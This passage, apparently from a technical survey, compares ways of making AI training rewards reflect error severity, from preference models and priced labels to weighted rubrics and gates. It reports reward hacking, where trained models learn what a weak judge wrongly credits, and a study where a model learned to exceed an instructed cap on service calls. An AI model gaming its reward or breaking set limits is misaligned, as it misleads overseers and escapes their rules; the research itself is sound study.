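Let i be "I don't know", j be "495 mg" and k be the overdose. Suppose annotators compared the overdose with each of the other two answers but never compared those two directly. They preferred "I don't know" to the overdose 99 percent of the time, and the overdose to "495 mg" 2 percent of the time. The formula then predicts that 67 percent would prefer "I don't know" to "495 mg". If training puts the first figure at 99.99 percent instead of 99, the prediction rises to 99.5 percent, and if training puts it at 98.01, the prediction falls to 50 percent. (The probabilities are from Xu and Kankanhalli's example, though they print 96 percent where their formula gives 99.5.) Whether the reward model favours abstaining over a near miss thus depends on tiny differences in how often it predicts people will prefer an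 overdose.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested this on a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one preference at 99 percent, varied a second from 0 to 100 percent in five-point steps, and left the third pair out of the data. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 100 percent after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings occurred where the theory didn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimization. They conclude that developers must either accept less robust models or weaken the strongest preferences. The second option is unattractive if rewards are meant to reflect severity, because the strongest preferences are usually about serious errors.

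### Why more comparisons do not help

Collecting more comparisons would make the percentages more accurate, but Whitfill and Slocum prove that it would not show which trade-offs between prompts are worth making. Training that improves a model's answers to some prompts often makes its answers to others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model came to fit the annotators' choices better on average, but on 27 percent of the examples it fitted them worse than before training.

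Their theorem concerns an algorithm f that picks a model from a set F, the models that training could produce. The developer has a preference ≽ over whole models, and D is a dataset of comparisons between outputs to the same prompt, all consistent with that preference. The theorem is that no algorithm can guarantee

$$f(D, F) \succsim \pi \quad \text{for every model } \pi \text{ in } F$$

for every possible set F and every possible preference. In words, no method that sees only such comparisons can always find the model the developer likes best.

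Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose Model A gives the right dose but writes a clumsy thank-you note, and Model B writes a graceful note but recommends the overdose. A hospital and a greeting-card company are each choosing between them.

| | Dose question | Thank-you note | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded comparison | A wins | B wins | – |
| Value to the hospital | A ahead by 100 | B ahead by 1 | A |
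| Value to the card company | A ahead by 1 | B ahead by 5 | B |

Both customers would fill in the comparisons identically, so the algorithm would return the same model to both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. Even a million more comparisons of the same kind would not change this.

The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often ordinal methods choose badly in practice, and it covers only comparisons within a prompt. An annotator who had to choose between fixing the dose and fixing the note would also be making an ordinal choice, and that choice would distinguish the hospital from the card company. With enough such choices, including choices between gambles, a developer could work out the full exchange rate. Knox and colleagues' indifference points use the same principle. People therefore don't need to state numbers, as long as someone asks them about trade-offs between different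 errors.

### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers directly how much worse one response is than another, using a method from economics called willingness to pay. The labeller puts the better response on top and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

The reward model then learns to make its gaps match the amounts:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\, r(x_n, y'_n) - r(x_n, y_n) - w_n \,\big)^2$$

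For item n, xₙ is the prompt, yₙ and y′ₙ are two responses, and wₙ is the price of moving from yₙ to y′ₙ. The fitted reward function r is the one with the smallest total squared error. If a pharmacist would pay $40 to replace "5,000 mg" with "500 mg" and 10 cents to replace "495 mg" with "500 mg", the fitted reward gaps are 40 and 0.1, so the exchange rate between the two errors is 400. Bradley-Terry training on the same two unanimous choices would keep widening both gaps for as long as it ran.

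Whitfill and Slocum also prove that maximizing the average of this reward always yields the developer's preferred model if every pair of responses to every prompt has a price.

Researchers tested the idea by collecting more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Labellers said that entering an amount made each item take only 6 to 10 percent longer. In one example with a high price, the worse response to a question about data structures was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low price, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal.

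Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a cardinal version that fits the prices, and compared each model's implied reward gaps with prices held out of training. The cardinal model's squared error was 55.92 percent lower. They reason that if the prices had been pure noise, the two errors would have been similar.

That reasoning is too generous to the cardinal model, because squared error rewards cautious predictions. Suppose the ordinary model's gaps were spread as widely as the prices but had no relation to them. A model that had learned nothing and predicted a gap of zero for every pair would then have half the error. Whitfill and Slocum report no such baseline. The ordinary model also was not trained on prices, so we would expect it to predict them less accurately than the cardinal model. The result is evidence against treating Bradley-Terry gaps as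 prices, but only weak evidence of how much the cardinal model learned.

Whitfill and Slocum's best evidence is an experiment small enough for people to judge whole models. Two models differed on only three prompts, and labellers gave choices and prices for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. The cardinal method favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, against 83.3 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 percent (they add up to more than 100 because labellers could be indifferent). The prices therefore helped in a situation close to the one in the theorem, although simple choices were enough in most cases. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded this one after it looked promising, which may have made the prices seem more useful than they are.

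In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the human labellers and supplied the exact gap between the two answers in each pair. The cardinal method reached a 50 percent higher average reward than DPO, and had made more progress after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps, as expected if it prioritizes the pairs that matter most. Real labellers don't supply exact gaps, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

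The third experiment used the prices people gave to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Every row of the table except the last shows how often the model favoured the response the labeller preferred, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
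| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. The cardinal model was no better overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. The scores themselves are much less impressive, since most are close to guessing. Whitfill and Slocum describe the last row as almost 55 percent more wins, which on a benchmark of 500 prompts means about 30 wins instead of 19. The style figures match 5 and 6 right answers out of 9, so that row may be based on very few pairs.

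The results also depend heavily on a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At three values of this setting, the cardinal model had price-weighted scores of 75.6, 56.7 and 28.2 percent. It beat DPO each time, but at the last value both models did far worse than guessing. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. None of the experiments counted dangerous errors.

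### What the prices assume

Money is convenient because it is a ratio scale that everyone knows how to use, whereas ratings from 1 to 5 are only ordinal. For prices to work as rewards, an extra dollar must be worth the same to the labeller whatever else they have spent, which economists call quasi-linear utility. This assumption is reasonable for small sums but fails for a fatal error, because nobody can pay more than they have.

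The label may also leave out the harm an error does to someone other than the labeller. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.6 million, so if a tenfold overdose had a 1 percent chance of killing the patient, that risk would be valued at $116,000. A labeller who earns about $15 an hour and is thinking of what a better chatbot answer is worth to them would probably not enter that much. Whitfill and Slocum intend the prices to represent the developer's preferences, but the labellers entered them.

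Labellers also differ in what they consider expensive. To make their amounts comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide them by each labeller's standard deviation. This works if everyone receives a similar mix of items. If one labeller had mostly medical questions and another mostly poems, dividing this way would make a bad rhyme look as serious as a bad prescription. Some labels were not in money; instead, labellers set one reference improvement to 1 and judged the others relative to it.

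Nobody actually paid the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Exaggeration would be harmless if everyone exaggerated every price by the same factor, since that would only rescale the rewards. But uneven exaggeration could distort them. For example, people might inflate the price of a safety fix because it sounds responsible, while giving an honest price for better formatting.

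The evidence also comes from only five labellers, some of them undergraduates. Each training item has one person's label, but a method that depends on exact amounts needs more than one. Whitfill and Slocum measured about 67 percent agreement between labellers on a small shared set. They paid bonuses for such agreement, which gave labellers a reason to guess what the others would enter.

Prices avoid the instability that Xu and Kankanhalli found, because a misclick by one annotator in a hundred no longer determines the size of a gap. But squared error is very sensitive to extreme values, so a single labeller who types 4,000 instead of 40 can distort the reward for similar answers. Capping the amounts would remove these typos, but also genuine judgements that an error is catastrophic.

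### Grades instead of prices

Developers had tried a cheaper kind of cardinal feedback before this. They asked annotators for a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, to take account of it. Write Δ for the reward of the preferred output minus the reward of the other, and σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The ordinary loss and two graded versions are

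$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta) \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

where m is a number that the developer assigns to each grade.

*Llama 2* introduced the margin version in 2023. Subtracting m means the gap must exceed m before the loss becomes small, so training pushes strongly preferred outputs further ahead. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that one set of margins Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades. Meta found that margins made its helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference.

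The margins also had a side effect that matters more for severity, which was to push the reward model's scores towards the extremes. Outputs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one, and larger margins made the split sharper. Meta warned that PPO, the training algorithm it used, can be sensitive to such a shift. A reward that sorts outputs into two groups is also close to a right-or-wrong reward, which the margins were supposed to improve on. A margin sets only a minimum gap between two answers' scores, so the gap for a slight preference can grow as large as the gap for a strong one.

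Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale, and that most developers who collect grades still reduce them to a simple choice before training. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set margins from the reward model's own confidence to avoid the cost of human grades. That may improve accuracy, but the margins again fail to reflect severity, since a model can be equally confident about a typo and an overdose.

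The scaled version, which comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, multiplies the loss by m. This has the same effect as showing the model a pair several times when the preference is strong. The table gives the loss for some combinations of gap and grade, where 1 means "slightly better" and 3 means "much better". A negative gap means the reward model ranked the pair the wrong way round.

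| Reward gap Δ | Grade m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin version penalizes a correct ranking quite heavily if the gap is too small, as in the third row. The scaled version penalizes serious ranking mistakes most heavily. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the scaled version scored 92.7, and the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5.

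This is thin evidence for using the grades. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so a difference of 1.2 points could partly reflect that selection. A reward model that predicted people's ratings of single responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, scored slightly higher, at 93.0. When the team trained chat models with the three losses built into DPO, the Arena-Hard scores were nearly the same, at 52.8 for plain, 52.6 for margin and 52.9 for scaled.

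RewardBench also checks only which response gets the higher reward, not by how much. The scaled loss doesn't tie the size of the gap to the grade either. If the reward model can rank every pair correctly, widening all the gaps can make the loss arbitrarily small, whatever the values of m. The weights matter only when pairs conflict, and then training favours the strongly preferred ones. In Wang and colleagues' best model, rewards on the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse of its pair.

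Another method from 2024 does set a definite gap for each grade. Afsharrad and colleagues describe how developers at Apple turned each grade into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, and trained the reward model to reproduce it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those probabilities correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 0.6. The chosen probabilities therefore make the gap for the strongest preference nearly five times as large as the gap for the weakest. All three methods need a number for each grade, so they are severity maps for pairs of outputs and carry the same risk of careless exchange rates.

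### Learning the boundaries from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues propose to learn these numbers instead. Their method divides the possible reward gaps into bands, one for each grade, and training adjusts the boundaries between the bands along with the rewards. Now let Δ be the first output's reward minus the second's, so that it can have either sign. The probability that an annotator picks a given grade is

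$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta)$$

where the two ζ values are the upper and lower boundaries of that grade's band. If the boundaries for "better" are 1 and 2, a gap of 1.5 makes that grade likelier than a gap of 4 does. Unlike a margin, a band can therefore penalize a gap for being too large.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's graded comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. It ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They also measured the size of each error by subtracting the better response's reward from the worse one's. The average was 0.501 with learned boundaries and 3.827 without, which they describe as an 87 percent reduction in the severity of errors.

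The second comparison is unfair because the two models' rewards are on different scales. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, training can keep lowering the loss by making the boundaries and rewards larger, so they add one that keeps the boundaries, and therefore the rewards, from growing. The plain model had no such penalty, and they report the raw gaps without adjusting for scale. Multiplying every reward from their own model by 7.6 would raise its average error to 3.827 without changing any of its rankings. GRPO's rescaling would cancel that multiplication.

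The largest errors support this explanation. The largest error was about 2.5 with learned boundaries and about 20 without, which was about five times the average error in both models. If learned boundaries had specifically removed the worst misrankings, that ratio should have fallen. "Severity" here means how confidently the reward model ranked a pair wrongly, not how much harm a wrong answer would do.

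The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on scale, but it is relative to a plain model that ignores the grades. The results are mixed against the margin, scaled and probability methods. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks with three models and two datasets, and their main method had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations.

A better test of the idea is whether the reward gap predicts the annotators' grade on new pairs. To compare models with different reward scales, the researchers fitted grade boundaries to the margin, scaled and probability models after training. On 448 pairs, the model with jointly learned boundaries predicted the exact grade 29.7 percent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 percent of the time. The best figures for the other methods were 16.1 and 48.7 percent. Its reward gaps therefore reflect more of the annotators'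 judgement, though it still gets most exact grades wrong.

This would hardly change scores on benchmarks that test only the ranking. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label up or down one grade at random, the RewardBench average was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the correct labels. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to annotation errors. It also means a developer could get the strength of most preferences slightly wrong and see almost no change in the score.

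If annotators can't record a distinction, no choice of loss can recover it. NVIDIA told its annotators to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other was not, and also if the two differed greatly in readability and formatting. Because "much better" is the top grade, there is no limit to how much worse the other answer can be. A pair whose worse answer gives a lethal dose can get the same grade as a pair whose worse answer has a badly formatted list, and the training data would not distinguish the two errors.

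## The case for weighted checklists written for each task

A checklist has a separate item for each fault, so unlike a single grade for the whole answer, it can distinguish a lethal dose from a badly formatted list. Supporters of weighted checklists write one for each training prompt, assign a weight to each item, and use an answer's score on the checklist as its reward.

Advocates of weighted checklists argue that the severity of an error depends on the question. A severity map leaves that judgement to whoever grades the errors, but the person writing a checklist can make it in advance. For example, the checklist can require the exact figure in a calibration record and accept a rounded one on a hospital ward.

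Training needs thousands of prompts, so in practice language models write most of the rubrics.

### From checklist to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate weighted checklist for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a model from OpenAI read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without further context, and put each criterion into one of four classes. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The fourth class, pitfalls, covers frequent or high-risk mistakes and has a weight of 0.9. Pitfalls are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

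The researchers tried two ways of turning the checklist into a reward. In the explicit version, a language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the class labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

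They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric, the best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 percent. (Both figures are relative, not percentage points.)

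A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All three rubric rows in the table use the implicit version.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
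| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly outperformed rating against a reference answer, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points.

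The researchers also tried one fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt, and it did worse because it missed what each question required. This supports writing criteria for each task. The evidence for weighting those criteria is much weaker, since the implicit version, which doesn't use the numerical weights, had the best results overall. The researchers found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

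### How small merits offset a serious error

The brittleness is easy to reproduce with the dose question. A short rubric in the same format might look like this.

| Class | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | States that the dose is 500 mg |
| Important | 0.7 | States how often to give it |
| Important | 0.7 | Tells the nurse to check for allergies |
| Optional | 0.3 | States whether to give it with food |
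| Optional | 0.3 | Names the common side effects |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids recommending more than the maximum safe dose |

Suppose the model recommends 5,000 mg and gets everything else right. That answer fails the essential criterion and the pitfall but earns 2.0 of the 3.9 available points, for a reward of 0.51. An answer that says only "500 mg" meets just those two criteria and earns 1.9 points, for a reward of 0.49. If GRPO compared only these two answers, it would make the overdose more likely.

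This is compensation, because the frequency, the allergy check, the food and the side effects together outweigh the dose. Failing an essential criterion lowers the score as much as missing 3⅓ optional ones, and two important criteria count for more than one essential criterion. The pitfall lowers the score slightly less than failing an essential criterion does, even when it represents a tenfold overdose.

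A heavier weight on the essential criterion can fix any single rubric. In this example, a weight above 1.1 would make the bare correct answer score higher. But ten more optional items would raise that threshold to 4.1, so a weight that is large enough for a short rubric may be too small for a long one. The implicit version might avoid this problem, since a sensible judge would give an answer containing an overdose 1 or 2 out of 10 however good the rest of it was. But a pharmacist couldn't then check how much the judge counted the overdose against the rest of the answer.

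### Gates and vetoes

Another solution is to stop adding. A gate cancels the whole reward when a specified failure occurs, so no number of lesser merits can make up for it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built one for models that answer questions about images. Their judge can give a criterion partial credit, and the reward is

$$r = m \sum_{k} w_k s_k$$

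where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is its score, from 0 to 1. The gate m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. Additional criteria therefore affect the reward only once the answer has passed the essential ones.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the gate to pitfalls, so a confirmed pitfall cancels the whole reward. Otherwise, half of the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the other half is the weighted share of the positive criteria that the answer meets.

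The next table applies each method to the dose rubric, with the weights unchanged and the total scaled from 0 to 1. "Full advice" means the answer meets all four important and optional criteria.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate on essentials | Veto on pitfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "500 mg" with full advice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "500 mg" alone | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| "495 mg" with full advice | 0.74 | 0 | 0.33 |
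| "I don't know the dose" with full advice | 0.74 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "5,000 mg" with full advice | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the overdose a lower reward than the bare correct answer. The gate does so by giving every wrong dose the same reward, as a right-or-wrong reward would. If a judge gave "495 mg" half credit, the gate would stay open and the reward would rise to 0.87. But Yu and colleagues grade numerical answers with an exact checker, which would score both 495 and 5,000 as 0.

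The veto reflects severity better because it separates the near miss from the overdose, but it has only one level. Tian and colleagues have the rubric's author give each pitfall a weight of −1 or −2, but the reward formula uses only the positive weights, so a mild pitfall cancels as much of the reward as a serious one.

Neither the veto nor the gate does much to discourage guessing. If the safe option is to answer "I don't know the dose", a guess earns more on average under the weighted sum as long as the risk of an overdose is below 53 percent. Under the veto the limit is 67 percent, and under the gate a guess is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. A gate can cancel the reward an answer has earned, but if the lowest reward is zero, a disastrous answer scores no lower than an honest admission that earns nothing. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a rubric method for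 the safety of AI agents, gives a penalty score to the part of the rubric in which an agent breaks a strict criterion.

Both systems did slightly better than rewarding right answers alone. Yu and colleagues trained on three collections of image questions, and the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first, 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. Tian and colleagues report a rise from 66.25 to 68.04 on tests of general ability and academic knowledge, and from 61.94 to 62.45 on visual mathematics, charts and logic.

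Each team changed several things at once, and neither reports a comparison of runs with and without its gate or veto, so these gains can't be attributed to the gate or veto alone. The benchmarks also mostly count correct answers, so the scores don't show whether the remaining errors became less serious.

A gate also depends heavily on the judge, because one mistaken verdict on an essential criterion can cancel a good answer or let a dangerous one through. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that was right about 95.0 percent of individual criteria but only 87.3 percent of whole answers. On answers written to trick it, the judge gave undeserved credit 18.0 percent of the time. To lower this rate, they have the judge only copy out the model's answer, without seeing the correct one, and a program then compares the two. The rate was 21.2 percent when the judge decided for itself.

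In one example, a model was asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. It wrote at length about the "main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. The judge gave the response full credit, but the stricter procedure gave it none because it contained no answer to copy out.

### Credit for missing content

Errors like this do more damage in training than in an exam, because the model learns to repeat whatever earned the credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

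The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. A panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, checked the results but never supplied rewards. At the start, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both domains.

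Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't trend upwards.

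Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench, so part of the 31 percent gain there may come from the models learning what that judge accepts. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is more reliable.

The judges' most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. This accounted for about a third of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. For example, if a rubric asked for "the dose and how often to give it", an answer that said only "twice a day" could pass. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

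A judge sometimes gives credit when the answer contains none of what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, since guidelines differ by region. The model only says that guidelines differ, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

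To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had a stronger model delete everything that earned the credit, leaving only generic statements. As a control, they deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
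| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the substance of an answer made only 11 points more difference than removing the filler. A reward that barely distinguishes answers with the content from answers without it can't reflect how serious the omission is, whatever weights it uses.

Fan and Yoon respond by asking the judge for three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three, so a high score on one check can't make up for a low score on another. High scores on some criteria can still make up for low scores on others. Their method sorts criteria into four severity classes, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and gives more weight during training to the classes that the model fails most often. It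 limits these changes so that a frequently missed nice-to-have can't outweigh a must-have, but several nice-to-haves together still can.

The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models, compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 2.59 points on questions about dental X-rays. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

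### Faults that nobody listed

The main objection to rubrics is that whoever writes one can list the facts a good answer contains, but not every way an answer could go wrong. This problem would remain even if the judge never made a mistake. The dose rubric penalizes overdoses, but a model could invent a drug interaction and tell the nurse to crush a slow-release tablet and still get a perfect score, because the rubric has no item for either error.

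Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in their medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

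To explain this, the researchers classified 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2 percent of the total weight, while items that require the judge to verify a claim, or that forbid something, made up 8.6 percent. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

| Type of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
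|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of content | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence of faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The model improved on what earned most of the reward and became slightly worse on what earned little. This matters for severity because the worst errors tend to be false or dangerous statements rather than a missing side effect or disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain the model with a different balance in the rubrics, so another feature of the training could have caused the decline.

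### Rewarding precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Eat Your Precision*. They had a language model increase the weights of the absence items and trained on the result. They also tested a more radical change, based on a distinction from information retrieval. A rubric score measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, but not precision, which they define as the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

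A judge decides whether each sentence is correct. To decide whether it is necessary, the method gives every rubric item one point of credit and splits it equally among the sentences that address the item. Five sentences that make the same point get a fifth of a point each. A sentence counts as necessary if its credit from all the items reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer. The reward, called FORK, then combines precision P and recall R:

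$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

When β is 1, this is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either quantity is low. Larger values of β give more weight to recall. A model can no longer earn a high reward by adding every fact that might be on the list, because the unnecessary ones reduce P.

The table shows the results for medical prompts, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The win rates measure how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

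| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length relative to original | Win rate, medical test set | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Absence items reweighted | 36.4 | 24.2 | 3.7 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
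| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Reweighting barely helped. The win rate rose by 5.4 points on one test and fell by 0.8 on the other, and the answers remained almost four times as long as the original model's. Raising the weights further might have helped more, but the result suggests that low weights weren't the main problem. Higher weights can't penalize an error that no item covers, such as an invented drug interaction. Adding two general items, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct, also left the trained model far behind the original. This is probably because a long answer nearly always fails such an item somewhere, so the model earns nothing for removing one of several false sentences.

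FORK largely solved the padding problem. Its recall was about 3 points lower than the standard rubric's, but its precision was more than twice as high. With β at 1.25, the model trained with FORK met 34.9 percent of presence items, close to the 35.3 percent under the standard reward. It met 42.9 percent of absence items, compared with 40.4 percent for the original model and 37.2 percent under the standard reward.

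The rubric may explain less of the improvement than these figures suggest. In the fifth row, a judge compared each answer with the original model's on coverage, necessity and correctness, and the reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The win rates with this simpler reward were within 3 points of FORK's. When Ryu and colleagues reworded the test judge's instructions, the simpler reward was slightly ahead on HealthBench, at 89.4 percent against 88.6. FORK has a clearer advantage in coverage of the rubric.

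FORK also gives every false sentence the same weight. Suppose the answer that recommends 5,000 mg devotes one sentence to each of its five points. Four of the sentences are correct and necessary, so its precision is 0.8. Its recall is still 0.51, which gives a reward of 0.625. The bare "500 mg" has perfect precision and earns 0.655. The correct answer is now slightly ahead, but a tenfold overdose lowers precision only as much as a wrong side effect would. To make the overdose count for more, someone would have to weight the sentences by how dangerous they are, including sentences that no rubric author had foreseen.

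## The case for limits on the worst failures

If a reward adds up an answer's merits and subtracts its faults, enough merits can offset even a disastrous fault. This remains true when each false sentence is weighted by its danger. Some developers hold that no amount of helpfulness should make up for certain failures, and that training should therefore limit how often these failures happen or how bad they get. The gates in rubrics apply the same idea to one answer at a time.

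A limit on how often a severe error may occur is often easier to state than a penalty for each one. A hospital can say that at most one answer in a thousand may contain a tenfold overdose, even though it can't say how many well-written notes would offset one.

Rewards for useful work can also teach a model to break rules it has been told to follow. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO to complete jobs using an outside service. In a quarter of the training tasks, the instructions capped calls to the service, but extra calls still went through and let the model finish more work. After 128 updates, the model gained by breaking the cap in 97.9 percent of test attempts. The reward already measured the work accurately, so measuring it better wouldn't have helped.

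### One request, three limits

Much of the research on limits concerns requests where the harmful answer is the one the user wants. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a colleague's home address to send a birthday card, and the chatbot can find it. The table shows twenty sampled answers with invented scores. Helpfulness h and safety s range from 0 to 1. The cost c measures harm and is negative for harmless answers.

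| Answer | Number of answers | h | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests sending the card to the office | 16 | 0.7 | 1 | −1 |
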